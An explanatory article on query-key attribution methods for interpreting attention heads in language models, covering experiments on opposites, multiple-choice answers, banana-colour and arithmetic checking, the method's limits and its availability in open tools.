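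The loadings showed that only a few heads carry these edges. "Opposite" features in the query and adjective features in the key help determine where these heads attend. A head that turns "small" into "large" would cause errors if it did so in every sentence, so it makes sense for its attention to depend on a request for an opposite.

When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "faible" ("weak"). The model therefore still had access to the concept of smallness but no longer reversed it. Suppressing the adjective features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

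### Multiple choice

For the question about the Second World War, the frozen graph had edges from "B" in the options to "B" in the answer. The repair linked those edges to a fairly small set of heads, and the heads to the "correct answer" features. A bias in the query makes the heads attend to correct answers in general, and they do so even more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

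Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features in the keys at the tokens of option B. In other versions, they also added the features to the tokens of option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. This goes further than the frozen graph because it connects the choice of a letter to the option the model has marked as right.

### Bananas and sums

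Haiku answers "Yes" when the prompt asks whether a banana is yellow and "No" when it asks whether a banana is red. The group expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it does.

The frozen graphs lead back from "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features receive strong input from "banana" and general noun features on the word "banana". The exact inputs differ slightly, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

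The difference comes from which attention heads carry these edges. One set, which the group calls concordance heads, carries them when the colour is right, and another, the discordance heads, carries them when it is wrong. In both sets, colour features in the query interact with banana features in the key, but with opposite effects.

| Stated colour | Concordance heads' scores | Discordance heads' scores | What the attending heads promote |
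|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raised | Lowered | Plausible property |
| Red | Lowered | Raised | Statement that doesn't fit |

The model therefore makes the comparison while computing attention scores. Both sets of heads read similar features from "banana", but their value paths turn those features into different outputs. A graph built with frozen attention patterns hides this because it shows what the edges connect but not which heads carry them.

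In the test, the group strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the yellow prompt, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to reverse an answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head may be enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject a sum because its result is far too large, without working out the right one.

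The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5", guided by a query feature for numbers that increase in steps of 5. Changing the 5 to a 6 reverses the effects on the two sets of heads. Again, the group found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum. Unlike the banana result, this account is based on attention patterns and attributions.

### From one prompt to a general rule

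An attribution explains one score in one text, so it may not describe what the head does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues examined how a head from the multiple-choice example behaved on ordinary text. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a sentiment label in one text and part of a dialogue in another.

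These cases involved different features, but the head's key weights map several of them close together. This suggests a single general behaviour, though the group is not fully convinced. The label "correct answer" therefore fits one feature in the match but is too narrow for the head.

Attributions can also suggest a rule that is too broad. The model splits a year into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and another head joins them. QK attributions pair a feature for "1" in the key with a feature for the other three digits in the query, which appears to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the group tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The group could not have predicted this limit from the attributions.

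The attributions can still be very useful for a single confusing case. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". The feature pair with the largest attribution combines an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This supports their reading that the head responds when a country doesn't fit its surroundings.

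### What the repair still misses

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention pattern also depends on competing scores. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to A if it is present and to B otherwise. Suppose B has a score of 4 and the first token in the text has a score of 0. B then receives 98% of the attention. If A is also present with a score of 8, B's share falls below 2%, although every term in B's score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can split the scores at all positions, including their negative terms, but they have to find the important competitors by hand.

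As mentioned earlier, Kamath and colleagues also leave position out of their explanation of induction.

Error nodes still interrupt traces, including the trace of the "correct answer" features. Those features appear to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but errors hide the rest of the trace. The group can explain how the model selects an answer it has marked as correct, but not how it comes to mark that answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reviewed this research across five organisations, report that errors also block important circuits in many transcoder graphs.

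Other heads may also compensate when researchers intervene. In the induction test, Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because some later heads began attending when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect. Freezing makes it easier to see what the chosen heads do but also suppresses the model's response to losing them. Head loadings have the same limit, since they record which heads carried an edge in one run, not which heads would have replaced them.

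### Availability in open tools

The circuit-tracer library does not appear to have added QK attributions by April 2026. In their November 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues say that the library's graphs often miss features relevant to attention, and they list attribution from attention patterns among the capabilities still to be added. Lin and colleagues announced an update in April 2026 that added support for another kind of transcoder and for loading local features, but they did not mention QK attributions.

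Anyone can get lists of query-key pairs from Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, but these pairs describe the trained Lorsa heads, not the model's own attention heads. Luger and colleagues have released the interface of HeadVis, their tool for studying a model's own heads, and a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B. The interface can display QK attributions, but researchers have to write the server that calculates them for their own model.
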